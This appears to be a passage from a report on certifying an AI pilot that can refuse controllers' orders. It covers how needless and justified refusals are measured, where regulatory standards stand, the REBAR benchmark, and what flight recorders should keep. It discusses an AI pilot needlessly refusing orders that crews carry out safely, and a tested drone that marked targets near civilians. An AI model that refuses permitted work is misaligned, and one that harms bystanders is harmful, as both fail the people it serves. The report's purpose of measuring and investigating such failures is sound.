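Needless refusals are the easiest failure to measure in real traffic. The AI pilot could run on crewed airliners without controlling them, receive the same orders as the crew and record what it would have done. If it would have refused an order that the crew carried out safely, the refusal would usually count as needless. This method would not show what happens after a refusal, because the aircraft would follow the crew's decision.

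Dangerous orders are too rare to test by waiting for real ones, so the makers have to create them in a simulator. Only 1 order in 100,000 is dangerous, so 10,000 dangerous orders would occur naturally only once in a billion orders had been given. If the AI pilot refuses all of 10,000 simulated dangerous orders, the upper bound on the share it would obey is 3 in 10,000. It would then obey a dangerous order at most about 3 times in a billion orders.

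That saving depends on knowing how common dangerous orders are and on simulating a realistic mix of them. If nobody thinks to include a wrong altimeter setting, running more trials will not test for it. The trials also have to be independent, because a million descents with the same weather, the same accent and slightly different speeds may provide little more evidence than one.

Flight tests are too few to establish rates like these. If the modified F-16's fourteen successful test scenarios had been random trials, they would have ruled out only failure rates above roughly 20%. Flight tests are more useful for checking the simulator. A test team could fly a few staged encounters, with the other aircraft safely offset in height, and compare the measured separations with the predicted ones. Webster and colleagues corrected their model through a similar comparison, using another simulator rather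 than a real aircraft.

### Where certification stands

At the start of December 2026, a company that wanted to certify an AI pilot would have had no finished European AI framework or joint machine-learning standard to test it against.

EASA's first proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to AVweb, the proposal was still awaiting responses to public comments in September. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) had reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, but it had not appeared by September. EASA's draft guidance of June also covers reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. Symbolic AI includes rule-based agents, so the guidance could eventually apply to software like the Executive.

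The clearest recent step in the United States is a plan for FAA and EASA leaders to hold regular reviews of certification pathways and flight deck automation, as reported in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026). The reviews may bring the two agencies' requirements closer together, but they do not give manufacturers a test to pass.

The main technical standard is a joint project of EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards organisation. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983. It covers machine learning, where it is hard to follow the usual practice of tracing each requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it. The joint committee began work in 2019 and described this problem in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). The draft went out for public comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation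 for ED-324*, 2025). That month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) told an FAA meeting that they aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. The target is now 31 December, and the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft. Supporting material, including an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, is due in June 2027.

Webster and colleagues say that regulators could not accept their proofs about rule-based software until the model checker itself had gone through a rigorous assessment, because a faulty checker could approve a faulty program.

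### A benchmark for ethical behaviour

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, May 2026) offers a way to turn broad principles into simulator tests. The benchmark was funded by DARPA, the US military research agency. It starts from five principles, such as reliability and traceability, and divides them into 43 attributes, then 121 behaviours, and then 135 observables, results that software can measure in a simulation. A language model turns a written scenario into a specification, and other software generates many variations of it.

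The researchers tested a small military drone that searched for objects such as a mobile radar. They ran 215 configurations at twelve levels of difficulty. The drone recognised objects well and usually completed its mission, but it often failed to hold back from marking targets near civilians, even in easy scenarios. They concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present. Testing only for mission success would have missed this failure, just as testing only for obedience would miss an AI pilot that follows an instruction to descend into traffic.

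A behaviour's score can hide a failure. Each passed observable scores roughly its difficulty, from 0 to 100, and the behaviour's score is the lowest among the observables the system passed. In one of the paper's examples, a system that passes observables of difficulty 30 and 80 scores 30. If it fails the easier one, its score rises to 80, and only a separate confidence figure, which falls from 100% to 50%, shows the failure. An AI pilot's makers should report results for valid, invalid, dangerous and safe orders separately.

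REBAR did not test civil flying or orders from controllers. Adapting it would take people who understand both robotics and air traffic control, and the researchers say that building the list of observables is already laborious. REBAR also cannot measure anything outside the simulation, such as whether a physical off switch works. Its simulator can replace the drone's own object recognition with perfect information, which would be particularly useful for testing refusals. If an AI pilot wrongly refuses an order when using its own object recognition but accepts it when given perfect information, the fault is probably in its perception rather than its decision rules.

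### Reconstructing a refusal

Investigators need the same distinction after a real flight. Fisher and colleagues argue that certification sometimes has to consider why a system acted as well as what it did. A car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit stored needs a different repair from one that speeds to avoid an accident. For an AI pilot's refusal, the recorder should keep:

| Record | What it helps an investigator establish |
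|---|---|
| Original radio sound and data link messages, with times | What the controller sent |
| The stored order and the readback | Whether the AI pilot understood it |
| Results of the checks on the sender | Whether the AI pilot had reason to accept the sender's authority |
| Raw sensor data, and the traffic, terrain and weather identified from them | Whether the sensors or their interpretation were wrong |
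| Estimated danger of obeying and of each alternative, with the threshold in force | Why the AI pilot refused |
| Plans compared, and the concerns each one violated | Why it offered that alternative |
| The refusal message, all replies, the remote pilot's screen and any attempt to overrule | What people knew and did |
| Software version, settings and authority table | Which program made the decision |
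| Flight path and control movements | Whether the aircraft did what it announced |

The recorder should keep the same information for orders the AI pilot obeyed as for those it refused. Otherwise nobody could calculate how often it refuses, or find the dangerous orders it should have refused.

Suppose an AI pilot refuses an order to descend because of traffic at 33,000 feet, and the controller later reports that there was none. Investigators load the same version of the software, replay the recorded data, and get the same refusal. When they remove the radar return and replay the data again, the software accepts the order, so the refusal depended on that return. The raw data contain a faint three-second echo that the software had classified as an aircraft. The decision rules worked as intended, and the software that interprets the radar needs the repair.

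If the first replay had produced an acceptance instead, either the record would be incomplete or part of the software would behave differently when given the same input. Language models often give different answers to the same input, so the recorder has to store the model's output from the flight. Running the model again afterwards might give investigators an order that the aircraft never acted on.
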